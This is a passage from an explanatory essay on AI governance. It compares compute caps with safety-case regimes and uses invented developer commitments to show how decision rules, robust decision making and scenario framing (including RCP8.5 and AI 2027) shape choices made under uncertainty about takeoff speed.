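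Limits on computing power provide another comparison. According to Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a 15 percent cap on the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. A simpler model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows a check. Computing power doubles every six months, and a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. The takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI lasts 18 months if half of all compute goes to capabilities research. With a different share *x*, it lasts

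12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)) months

Halving the share to 25 percent extends the takeoff to only 22 months, because compute keeps growing and a slower developer therefore has more of it at each later stage. With a share of 15 percent, the formula gives about 25 months, a little over seven months longer than the baseline. Larsen and Dean's illustration starts from 64 percent instead of 50. If a 64 percent share produces the 18-month takeoff, cutting it to 15 percent adds about nine months. Timing could explain part of the remaining difference, since a cap that starts in January 2027 may also slow progress before the Automated Coder arrives. Two models with much in common thus give delays several months apart for the same policy, which is enough to determine whether a safeguard that takes nine months to prepare is ready in time.

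Gan's paper also models what happens if only one developer slows down. In the baseline case, three competing developers complete the takeoff in 18 months, whereas under a rule that maximised their joint interests it would take 69 months. If just one of them adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. The size of this effect depends on an assumed commercial prize for finishing first. Its direction is more credible, and is a reason to simulate a voluntary commitment twice, once with every developer bound by it and once with only the developer that made it.

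### Adding safety research to the model

All of these results are about dates, so they would be the same whatever Anthropic did during the six-week delay. The company used it to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A test that records only the delay leaves out this work and overrates a developer that waits and does nothing.

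*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tries to measure what the time is worth. In this model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, here called Z, which reduces the danger from every later AI system:

monthly hazard = hazard without protection × e^(−Z)

The hazard is the monthly rate at which people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not already lost it. Each increase of 0.69 in Z halves the hazard. A regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling close to the 1 percent per company that the AI Futures Project used as an example. The regulator also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

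The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research produces protection quickly enough, and nobody knows how quickly it will. In Gan's numerical scenario, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. This takes about 17 months if all compute goes to safety research and the research is as productive as the scenario assumes. Development can last at most 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. The true threshold is somewhat higher because capabilities research also needs compute.

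Gan proposes a "learn-then-replay" strategy, in which the developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed. It can catch up because compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half and spend the rest on safety. This strategy needs safety research to be at most 21 percent more productive than the theoretical minimum. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years, which few companies would volunteer to give up.

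Gan takes the 75 percent judgement from the AI Futures Project, and the productivity figure is chosen to fit that group's other judgements. A reader who thinks catastrophe unlikely has no reason to accept the 8 percent either. The structure of the argument is more useful than the numbers. Many commitments, like Version A, are written as if safeguards take a known time to install. If a safeguard needs a research breakthrough, its installation time is uncertain, and the tester should vary it as widely as the takeoff speed.

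In the model, delay also does not always reduce danger. Some of the danger comes from building more capable systems, and some builds up each month that a dangerous system is in use. A developer that slows down without learning how to make its current system safer is therefore exposed to that system for longer. A developer may also respond too late. In Gan's companion paper, an 18-month takeoff reaches the halfway mark of its capability scale only after about 15 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months. A developer that crossed its threshold at the halfway mark and needed 9 months to respond would finish half a year after the takeoff ended.

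### Compute caps or safety cases

A developer or government can slow AI down by a fixed amount or only when it looks dangerous. A compute cap slows it by a fixed amount. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log all the work their chips do, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They admit that the boundary is hard to define crisply. They would count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, the reverse of the exemption in Anthropic's waiting period.

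The second approach relies on a safety case, an argument by the developer that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's objections. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors will therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and may end up approving dangerous models. A rule about deployment also does not stop thieves from stealing a company's research before it deploys anything. The approach may also slow developers too late. Westover compares this to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may turn out to be weaker than expected.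 The calculation for Version A, where an expected 17 months turned out to be fewer than 8, is an example of this.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards than cap compute, though his essay gives no values for the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar idea as a checkpoint, where a model that reached a defined capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Unlike a cap, this gives developers a reason to solve safety problems, because those that do can move faster. It also doesn't restrict useful but harmless work. Westover doesn't entirely reject the principle, and wants governments to develop a science of risk assessment while other restrictions hold back progress.

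The AI Futures Project was more favourable to risk limits a few months earlier. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that their best guess at the ideal system was a maximum risk level enforced by independent assessors, though it would take time to prepare and might be difficult to run competently. Westover's later argument is mainly about what would work now, so the two positions are compatible, but the group has clearly become more worried about waiting for good assessments.

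Fist, Khan and colleagues combine the two approaches in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first specify when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and would encourage companies to move resources away from the most dangerous work only after developers crossed that threshold. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. Their plan would avoid restricting developers if the danger never came, but in a fast takeoff it would have the same weakness as Version A, because somebody still has to notice in time that developers have crossed the threshold.

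Gan's model helps explain why the disagreement persists. A cap on compute fixes the pace of development but leaves the risk uncertain, while a limit on risk leaves the pace uncertain. Someone who fears losing to a rival wants to know how long the delay will be, and someone who fears catastrophe wants to know how much danger will remain. If safety research is unproductive enough, no rule can satisfy both.

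Caps are also much easier to test than safety cases, because a cap goes into a takeoff model as one number. To simulate a safety case, the tester has to guess how accurate the evidence would be, how often auditors would reject it and how long the company would take to respond. It would be a mistake to favour caps because a computer can produce an exact date for them. The case for caps currently rests more on Westover's doubts about risk assessment than on any simulated delay, and those doubts are reasonable while nobody can say what a convincing safety case would contain. Someone would still have to decide when to lift a cap, and that also requires a way to judge safety.

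### When a simulation becomes a forecast

A single run with fixed inputs is a stylised scenario. For example, the row of the earlier table where f is 0.5 shows what would follow from that value, and readers can use it without believing that f is actually 0.5.

To produce a forecast, the modeller has to state how likely different inputs are. Usually this means giving each input a probability distribution, drawing thousands of combinations and running the model on each one. The forecast probability of reaching a milestone by a certain date is the proportion of runs that reach it by then. Lifland's median delays come from distributions of this kind, while the example trajectory Lifland offers readers to explore is a single scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, which is also a forecast, although it comes from judgement rather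 than simulation.

Suppose that 0.5, 0 and −0.5 are equally likely values of f in the simple equation. Their average is 0, and a run with f at 0 takes 30 months to complete five doublings. But the average of the three results is 38 months, because the slow case takes so much longer. The fast case takes only 17 months, which neither average shows. A run that uses the average of every input therefore doesn't necessarily give the average result, and may not be the most informative one for testing a commitment.

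The same weights combine the three results for Version A into a single probability. If a model crosses the threshold after two doublings, Version A works whenever f is 0 or −0.5 and has a 56 percent chance of working when f is 0.5. With equal weights, its overall chance is about 85 percent. Someone who gives 0.5 a weight of 80 percent would put the figure at about 65 percent. Both calculations use the same equation and the same promise, and differ only in the weights. A tester who doesn't want to defend any weights should report the three results separately.

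## Comparing commitments when scenarios have no probabilities

A developer has to publish one commitment before anyone knows which scenario will come closest to events, so separate results for each scenario aren't enough to choose one. Several decision rules allow the developer to choose without estimating how likely the scenarios are. Applying different rules to the same results can lead to different choices, so a tester needs to know what each rule takes into account.

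### Two alternatives to Version A

Suppose the developer compares two other invented commitments with Version A, its promise to test every 3 months and then spend 6 months installing stronger security.

Under Version B, the developer tests monthly and prepares most of the security in advance, which leaves 2 months of work. The longest delay is 3 months, so the security is ready in time in the slow scenario, which allows 24 months, and in the medium one, which allows 6. The fast scenario allows only 2 months, so the security may be up to 1 month late, compared with up to 7 months under Version A.

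Under Version C, the developer tests monthly and, once a model crosses the threshold, stops training until the security is ready. It prepares nothing in advance, so the stop lasts 6 months. Even in the fast scenario, monthly testing detects the crossing no later than halfway to the harm level, and training stops there. Rivals continue during the stop, making half a year of progress at the 2025 pace in the slow scenario and six years' worth in the fast one.

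The table gives an invented loss for each result (higher is worse). Each loss combines the cost of tests, security work and lost training time with a judgement of how bad it would be if thieves reached the developer's models before the security was ready.

| Invented commitment | Stall | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Version B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
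| Version C | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Version B costs 10 even if AI progress stalls, because the developer pays for the early work whether or not that work turns out to be needed. Version C costs only 2 in that scenario, for the extra tests, but 40 once a model crosses the threshold and training stops. Using the same 40 at every speed probably understates the cost in the fast scenario, where rivals would advance the most during the stop. The table also still relies on a probability, because the 70 for a month's lateness depends on how likely a theft would be during that month.

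### Four rules that need no probabilities

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. A developer can discard a dominated option without discussing probabilities. It can't discard any version here, because Version A has the lowest loss in the stall and slow scenarios, Version B in the medium one and Version C in the fast one.

The worst-loss rule, also called minimax, selects the option whose highest loss is lowest. The highest losses are 100 for Version A, 70 for Version B and 40 for Version C, so the rule selects Version C. The mathematician Abraham Wald, with whom the rule is associated, applied results about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to statistical decisions in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949). Preparing for the worst makes good sense against an opponent who can see your plans and wants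 to defeat them, such as a thief planning to steal model weights. But nobody sets the takeoff speed to defeat a particular developer's security.

The worst-regret rule bears the name of Leonard Savage, who discussed statistical decisions in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret measures how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice for the scenario that occurred:

regret = loss from the option chosen − lowest loss available in that scenario

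The lowest available losses are 0, 5, 10 and 40. Subtracting them from each row gives the regrets.

| Invented commitment | Stall | Slow | Medium | Fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Version B | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Version C | 2 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 35 |

This rule selects Version B. Version C's regret is largest in the slow scenario, where the developer stops training for six months even though, under Version A, it would have had the security ready at least 15 months early.

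Regret depends on which other options are on the list. Without Version A, the lowest losses would be 2, 10, 10 and 40, and Versions B and C would tie, each with a worst regret of 30. Version A comes last under this rule, but including it breaks the tie between the other two. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the result.

Savage himself described several faults in the rule, according to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). For example, it often fails to put the options in a simple order, and members of a group can manipulate it by misstating how much weight they give to different futures. Savage later listed minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), where he preferred personal probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. On that view, the developer should state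 its beliefs about takeoff speed, however uncertain they are.

A fourth rule sets a limit on the acceptable loss and selects the option that stays within it in the most scenarios. It resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", or looking for an option that is good enough. With a limit of 20, Version B is acceptable in three scenarios, Version A in two and Version C in one, so the rule selects Version B. But a limit of 5 would favour Version A, and a limit of 40 would favour Version C, which stays within 40 in all four scenarios. The developer needs to justify the limit with a reason it could have given before seeing the table.

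### Equal weights are probabilities

Another common approach is to average the losses across the scenarios. Version B has the lowest average, at 25, followed by Version C at 30.5 and Version A at 41.25.

A plain average gives the same answer as assigning each scenario a probability of 25 percent, so it is not neutral. Few people who use the average would defend giving that probability to a takeoff at twelve times the 2025 pace.

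The weights also change whenever someone divides a scenario. Suppose the tester splits the fast scenario into one with a single leading developer and one with several close rivals, and the losses are the same in both. Each of the five scenarios now has a weight of 20 percent, so a fast takeoff has 40 percent. The average loss rises to 34 for Version B but only to 32.4 for Version C, so Version C wins even though nobody has learned anything new about AI or either promise.

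Splitting a scenario in this way does not affect dominance, the worst loss or the worst regret, because those rules don't count scenarios. They are more sensitive to which extremes the set contains. If the tester removed the fast scenario, Version B's worst loss would be only 10, and the worst-loss rule would select Version B instead of Version C.

### Why the rules disagree

Version B is 30 points better than Version C in the slow and medium scenarios and 30 points worse in the fast one. The worst-loss rule uses only each option's highest loss, so Version B's advantage at lower speeds doesn't affect the result. The worst-regret rule counts the loss from stopping unnecessarily, and the average counts every difference. The limit rule checks only whether each loss is acceptable, so a loss just over the limit counts the same as a catastrophic one.

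A tester can see how much this matters by changing the loss for Version B in the fast scenario and leaving everything else alone.

| Rule | Choice when that loss is 70 | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst loss | Version C | A loss below 40 |
| Smallest worst regret | Version B | A loss above 75 |
| Within 20 in the most scenarios | Version B | No increase, however large |
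| Equal weights | Version B | A loss above 92 |

The developer therefore needs to discuss how bad it would be for the security to arrive a month late in a fast takeoff. Raising the estimated loss from 70 to 76 is a small revision, but it would change the choice under the worst-regret rule to Version C. Under the limit rule, Version B would still be chosen even if the loss were 7,000. The limit rule is therefore unsuitable for a promise about catastrophes unless the developer adds a second, higher limit that no scenario may exceed.

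The rules also require different amounts of information. The tester only has to rank the options within each scenario to apply dominance. The worst-loss rule also requires comparisons between scenarios, such as whether a six-month stop in a slow takeoff is worse than a late safeguard in a fast one. For regret and averages, the tester has to say how much worse one outcome is than another, which means putting engineers' time and the theft of a dangerous model on one numerical scale. People who object to the result may be objecting to that scale.

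### Robust decision making

Four scenarios are easy to check by hand, but a promise that does well in all of them could fail at speeds in between. Robust decision making is a method for finding such failures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them.

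The analyst runs a candidate policy through hundreds to millions of possible futures, and a computer searches for those where the policy has high regret. People then work out what the failures have in common, change the policy and repeat the search. Lempert and colleagues call a policy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. This is looser than the worst-regret rule, because a robust policy can still fail badly in a few futures, as long as the analyst identifies them.

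Their main example concerns economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. They tested 16 policies that sped up the reduction in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount, and found that none was robust. One of these, "Slight Speed-Up", did well in three scenarios modelled on an earlier set by another group. In a wider range of futures, it failed badly where growth outpaced cleaner production, at least for anyone who cared about the environment and poorer countries. One of the three original scenarios was close to the futures where it failed, so a slightly different assumption could have reversed the result. A much stronger policy, "Crash Effort", succeeded in those futures but imposed unnecessary costs in others.

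The researchers then replaced the fixed increase with a target to meet by 2010. A computer search from 500 random starting points found a future in which speeding up cleaner production in poorer countries cost about ten times the historical amount. In that future, insisting on the target stopped those countries' economies from growing. The next version relaxed the target if the cost exceeded 1 percent of GDP. It had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. The researchers then stopped redesigning the policy and calculated how likely those 51 futures would have to be for another policy to be better.

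The exercise used a simple model and was presented as a demonstration. The 51 failures make up about 2 percent of the sample, but that share depends on the ranges from which the computer drew its futures, so it is not a 2 percent chance of failure.

The same thing happens with the invented commitments. If the gap between the threshold and the harm level is *G* years of progress, a takeoff at speed *s* leaves 12*G* ÷ *s* months. Version A needs 9 months, Version B needs 3, and Version C needs only 1 because training stops as soon as a test reveals the crossing. Version A is therefore sure to work at speeds up to 4*G* ÷ 3, Version B up to 4*G*, and Version C up to 12*G*.

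| Invented commitment | Highest speed at which it is sure to work | With a gap of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4*G* ÷ 3 | About 2.7 |
| Version B | 4*G* | 8 |
| Version C | 12*G* | 24 |

Suppose the tester tries every whole-number speed from 1 to 30 with gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, which makes 120 cases. Version A is sure to work in 12 of them, Version B in 40 and Version C in 96. If the tester stops at a speed of 10 instead, Version B is sure to work in 32 of 40 cases, so its success rate rises from a third to four fifths even though the promise is the same.

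However, Version B can still be late whenever the speed exceeds four times the gap. Knowing this condition for failure is more useful to a developer than knowing a success rate, because the developer can see what it would have to measure and how it might improve the promise. It could add a stop to Version B that applies only above that speed. With most of the security already in place, the stop would last 2 months instead of 6. The tester would then add the new version to the list and search for the conditions in which it failed.

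### Recent applications to AI

Three publications from 2026 apply parts of this approach to AI, though none of them calculates regret for a developer's commitment.

In March 2026, Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* recommended robust decision making because developers and governments may never agree on how likely the dangers are. Mengesha asks whether policies and institutions would keep working if their assumptions failed, and finds that developers' policies focus much more on preventing a disaster than on coordinating the response to one. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for the same set of scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post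 bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

A registry like this could improve the loss table. The loss from stopping under Version C depends on what rivals do during those six months, which the developer can only guess now. If rivals had filed plans to stop at the same threshold, the loss of 40 might be much too high. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans they had no ability or intention to carry out, and that an exception for rivals, however transparent, relaxes a commitment.

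*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) examines what governments should be able to do in a crisis. It covers 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each scenario, it rates whether each government capability would be useful, whether officials could use it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might cause. Several decision rules can be applied to these ratings. For instance, a "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing serious harm. This is closer to the limit rule than to Savage's calculation.

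Most of the rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that held more widely, a government could start on those capabilities before deciding how much risk it would accept. But the ratings are the researchers' own and cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. The researchers describe the results as illustrative.

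They also say that leaving out weights is "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting. They cite an American emergency planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own set probably leans towards severe cases, since they chose the more severe scenario whenever more than one fitted the same combination of features.

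The third publication is Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, also from August. The report, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends 23 "low-regret" measures. Each is supposed to meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
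- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It doesn't create a regulatory system that others are likely to misuse.

The third criterion limits the acceptable loss in a scenario like the stall. Version B could meet it if better security also protected the developer from ordinary theft, and one of the 23 measures is to develop and try out security guidelines for model weights. Version C loses less in a stall but would probably fail the fourth criterion, since a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

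The criteria do not include a matching test for a fast takeoff. A measure can have few downsides if the danger never comes but do far too little if it does, so its regret in Savage's sense would be high. The report partly acknowledges this. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's centre for testing AI, but adds that managing the response to automated AI research would probably take much more.

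Whether a measure is "low-regret" also depends on who is judging. The list includes increasing the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build, which are meant to extend America's lead and so gain time to manage the risks. Someone who thinks extra computing power would mainly speed up the takeoff could expect to regret those measures a great deal.

### Does robustness favour costly caution or weak measures?

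Critics can raise opposite objections to robustness, and the invented example partly supports both. The worst-loss rule selects Version C, which costs 40 in the slow scenario, where Version A would have cost 5. The rule also becomes more demanding as the tester adds faster scenarios. With a gap of 2 years, even Version C can be late at speeds above 24, so the developer would need a stricter promise. If the table left out the benefits of AI, the safest option would eventually be to build nothing. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that an unlikely catastrophe can make such rules give unreasonable results.

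The tester can partly fix this by counting the harms of caution, including delayed products and safety research that the developer can no longer do. Under the worst-regret rule, an unnecessary stop then counts as a mistake, and the choice in the example changes from Version C to Version B. The tester also has to remove any scenario that turns out to be impossible. Removing one merely because it seems unlikely reintroduces a probability judgement, which the tester should acknowledge.

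The concern about weak measures is harder to answer. Rules that count acceptable results favour promises that help a little in many scenarios, even if they fail when the stakes are highest. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions ranked at or near the top under most rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome of a crisis, it qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 percent, the highest share. A government that prepared only the most widely useful capabilities might coordinate well during a crisis but be unable to stop it.

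A commitment can also have low regret in a scenario where it fails badly, if the other available commitments do about as badly. A tester should therefore report losses alongside regrets. If even the best commitment has a very high loss, changing the decision rule won't help, and the developer needs a new commitment.

A promise that becomes stricter as conditions change can avoid some of the waste of Version C and some of the failures of Version B. Lempert and colleagues found that such policies did better than any fixed one, but warned that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptable to put off hard choices. A developer that offers a mild promise now and a stronger one later should therefore state which measurement will trigger the stronger one, and should already have done enough of the work to carry it out in time.

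## How scenarios without probabilities mislead decisions

A developer can choose between commitments without saying how likely any scenario is, for instance by picking the commitment with the smallest worst-case regret. But people who read its scenarios will still form beliefs about how likely they are. Those beliefs depend partly on evidence about AI, but also on how detailed a story is, how easily readers can picture it and how many versions of it they have seen. Readers may also mistake a scenario meant as an example for an estimate.

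### Detailed stories seem likelier than they are

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports geometric means of 0.14 percent for the first group and 0.47 percent for the second.

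An invasion followed by a suspension of relations can't be likelier than a suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where the longer story comes true. But the invasion gives a reason for the suspension, which makes it easier to believe. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the chance of such a flood anywhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the chance of one caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1 percent.

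A story about takeoff can easily have ten steps. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent

A reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the whole story is likely, when the odds against it are about eight to one. The story can still be useful, because a commitment seldom depends on all ten steps. The invented Version A, under which a developer may need 9 months to secure its model, fails in the medium scenario because only 6 months are available. It would fail in any other story that left the same 6 months, with or without a theft or a summit in Beijing. The developer's concern is the chance of having too little time, which may be far higher than the chance of any one story in which that happens.

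Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others, discusses this trade-off in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to dispute and build on. The writers made themselves choose particular goals for the misaligned AI in their story, although Lifland recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

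He also explains why choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't avoid the problem. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing extraordinary happens. A writer who follows that rule for two years produces an uneventful story. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one extraordinary event in two years is about 52 percent. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably contains too few such events, though he notes that critics could easily have attacked each one.

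The error that Tversky and Kahneman found was less common when they asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two thirds gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only a quarter did. Someone asked to picture 100 possible takeoffs and count those that match a story may therefore judge its likelihood more soberly than someone who has just read it through.

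### What imagining an outcome does to belief

Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that the students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll found a similar effect, again without new information, when students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team.

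Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, rated their chances of catching it lower than did students who had to imagine headaches and muscle aches. A takeoff at twelve times the 2025 pace is harder to picture than a slow one that resembles the past few years, so a poorly written fast scenario could leave readers less worried than before.

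*AI 2027* was written to be vivid. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. This is a reasonable way to interest people in a danger they have ignored. But the rewriting can't have added evidence about takeoff speed, so a reader whose estimate rose because of the prose has made the same mistake as Carroll's students.

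Difficulty in writing a scenario is harder to interpret. The group had trouble writing a hopeful ending that seemed realistic and didn't depend on solving the alignment problem within two or three months. Lifland thinks this taught them something useful about how hard it would be for rival countries to slow down for longer. He may well be right, but the difficulty could also reflect the limits of what a few like-minded people could imagine. Readers can tell which only if the writers name the obstacle that stopped them.

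Working through several scenarios can also make people's probabilities inconsistent. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered different futures for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might or might not secede. Probabilities for a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to one. After the specialists had worked through detailed scenarios for the various outcomes, theirs added up to considerably more than one, because each outcome had become more believable and they had not lowered the probabilities of the others to match. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and usually forecast better.

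Totals like these can be expensive for a developer. If its managers consider four scenarios separately, and each seems to have a 40 percent chance, they may pay for precautions against all four, including some they would not think worth the money if they compared the scenarios.

Developing scenarios may also reduce overconfidence. In experiments reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked business students to estimate uncertain quantities as ranges, and they gave wider ranges after developing several scenarios. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another, because a good story makes a neglected future more believable and so reduces overconfidence. The stories had to be plausible, however, and more extreme ones did not help in the same way.

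Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results are compatible, since in both cases scenarios led people to take more possibilities seriously. Whether that helps depends on how seriously they took those possibilities before. A management team that has planned only for progress at the 2025 pace probably needs this. A safety team that has spent two years reading about fast takeoffs may already give them too much weight, and another vivid story would make this worse. None of these experiments concerned AI, and many of the participants were students with nothing at stake, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a company.

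### How the number of scenarios changes the answer

Readers who see four scenarios may assume they are equally likely. If they do, whoever decides what counts as a separate scenario also sets the probabilities. In the invented loss table, counting the fast scenario twice changes the choice under equal weights from Version B to Version C, because Version B's average loss is then 34 and Version C's is 32.4.

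The same thing happens if the tester splits the stall into four scenarios, in which AI progress stops for lack of chips, data, electricity or investors. Version C wins again, with 18.3 against 18.6 (lower is better), because its losses in a stall are small. A tester who adds frightening scenarios and one who adds reassuring ones thus arrive at the same commitment, without either learning anything about AI.

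People do something similar when they judge probabilities directly. In a 1994 study, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each category they are given.

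This affects published scenario sets too. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from a stall to rapid acceleration, and the experts its researchers consulted generally expected one of the two middle scenarios. A reader who leans towards giving each scenario equal probability would assign nearly half the total to the two extremes, which would reflect the report's layout more than the experts' views.

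### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers have seen a scenario widely treated as a forecast. Around 2010, they developed four Representative Concentration Pathways, which describe how greenhouse gases might build up in the atmosphere, so that modelling groups could use the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for its extra heating in 2100 of 8.5 watts per square metre. The researchers attached no probabilities and warned that the pathways were not forecasts. RCP8.5 lay near the top of the range that other studies had produced for a world without climate policy.

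Scientists had good reason to use a high pathway, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. But many papers and news articles described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if nobody did anything more about emissions. The 2011 paper that introduced it, by Keywan Riahi and colleagues, had used the same phrase. The pathway also assumed no climate policy, so it was an obvious choice for readers who wanted to know what would happen without one.

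In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called it misleading to present RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as the expected future. RCP8.5 would require the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, more than some estimates of what is recoverable. It implied nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, while the policies then in place pointed to about 3°C. A city could reasonably build its flood defences for RCP8.5 if it wanted a wide safety margin, but if it mistook RCP8.5 for the expected future, it would get a much wider margin than it had meant to pay for.

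Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed that researchers should stop using RCP8.5. They replied in the same year that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within about 1 percent of the pathway, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Their evidence supports the pathway as a description of the near term, but does little to support the coal use it assumes for 2100. The two sides were partly arguing about different decades, which is easy to miss when the whole pathway has a label like "business as usual".

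The same thing could happen to the invented fast scenario. The tester chose its speed of 12 to leave the developer very little time. If a company's board heard it described as what happens when developers make no promises, the board would be hearing a forecast that nobody had argued for.

### *AI 2027* and the year in its title

Unlike RCP8.5, *AI 2027* is a forecast. Its writers called the story their best guess, so readers who took it as a prediction understood it correctly. The confusion was about what the year in the title represented.

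When the story appeared in April 2025, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, which made it the mode of their forecast. Many readers took it for the median, the date by which the writers thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving. The two can be years apart when the probabilities decline slowly over later years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 15 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls in 2030, and there is an 85 percent chance that AGI arrives in a year other than 2027.

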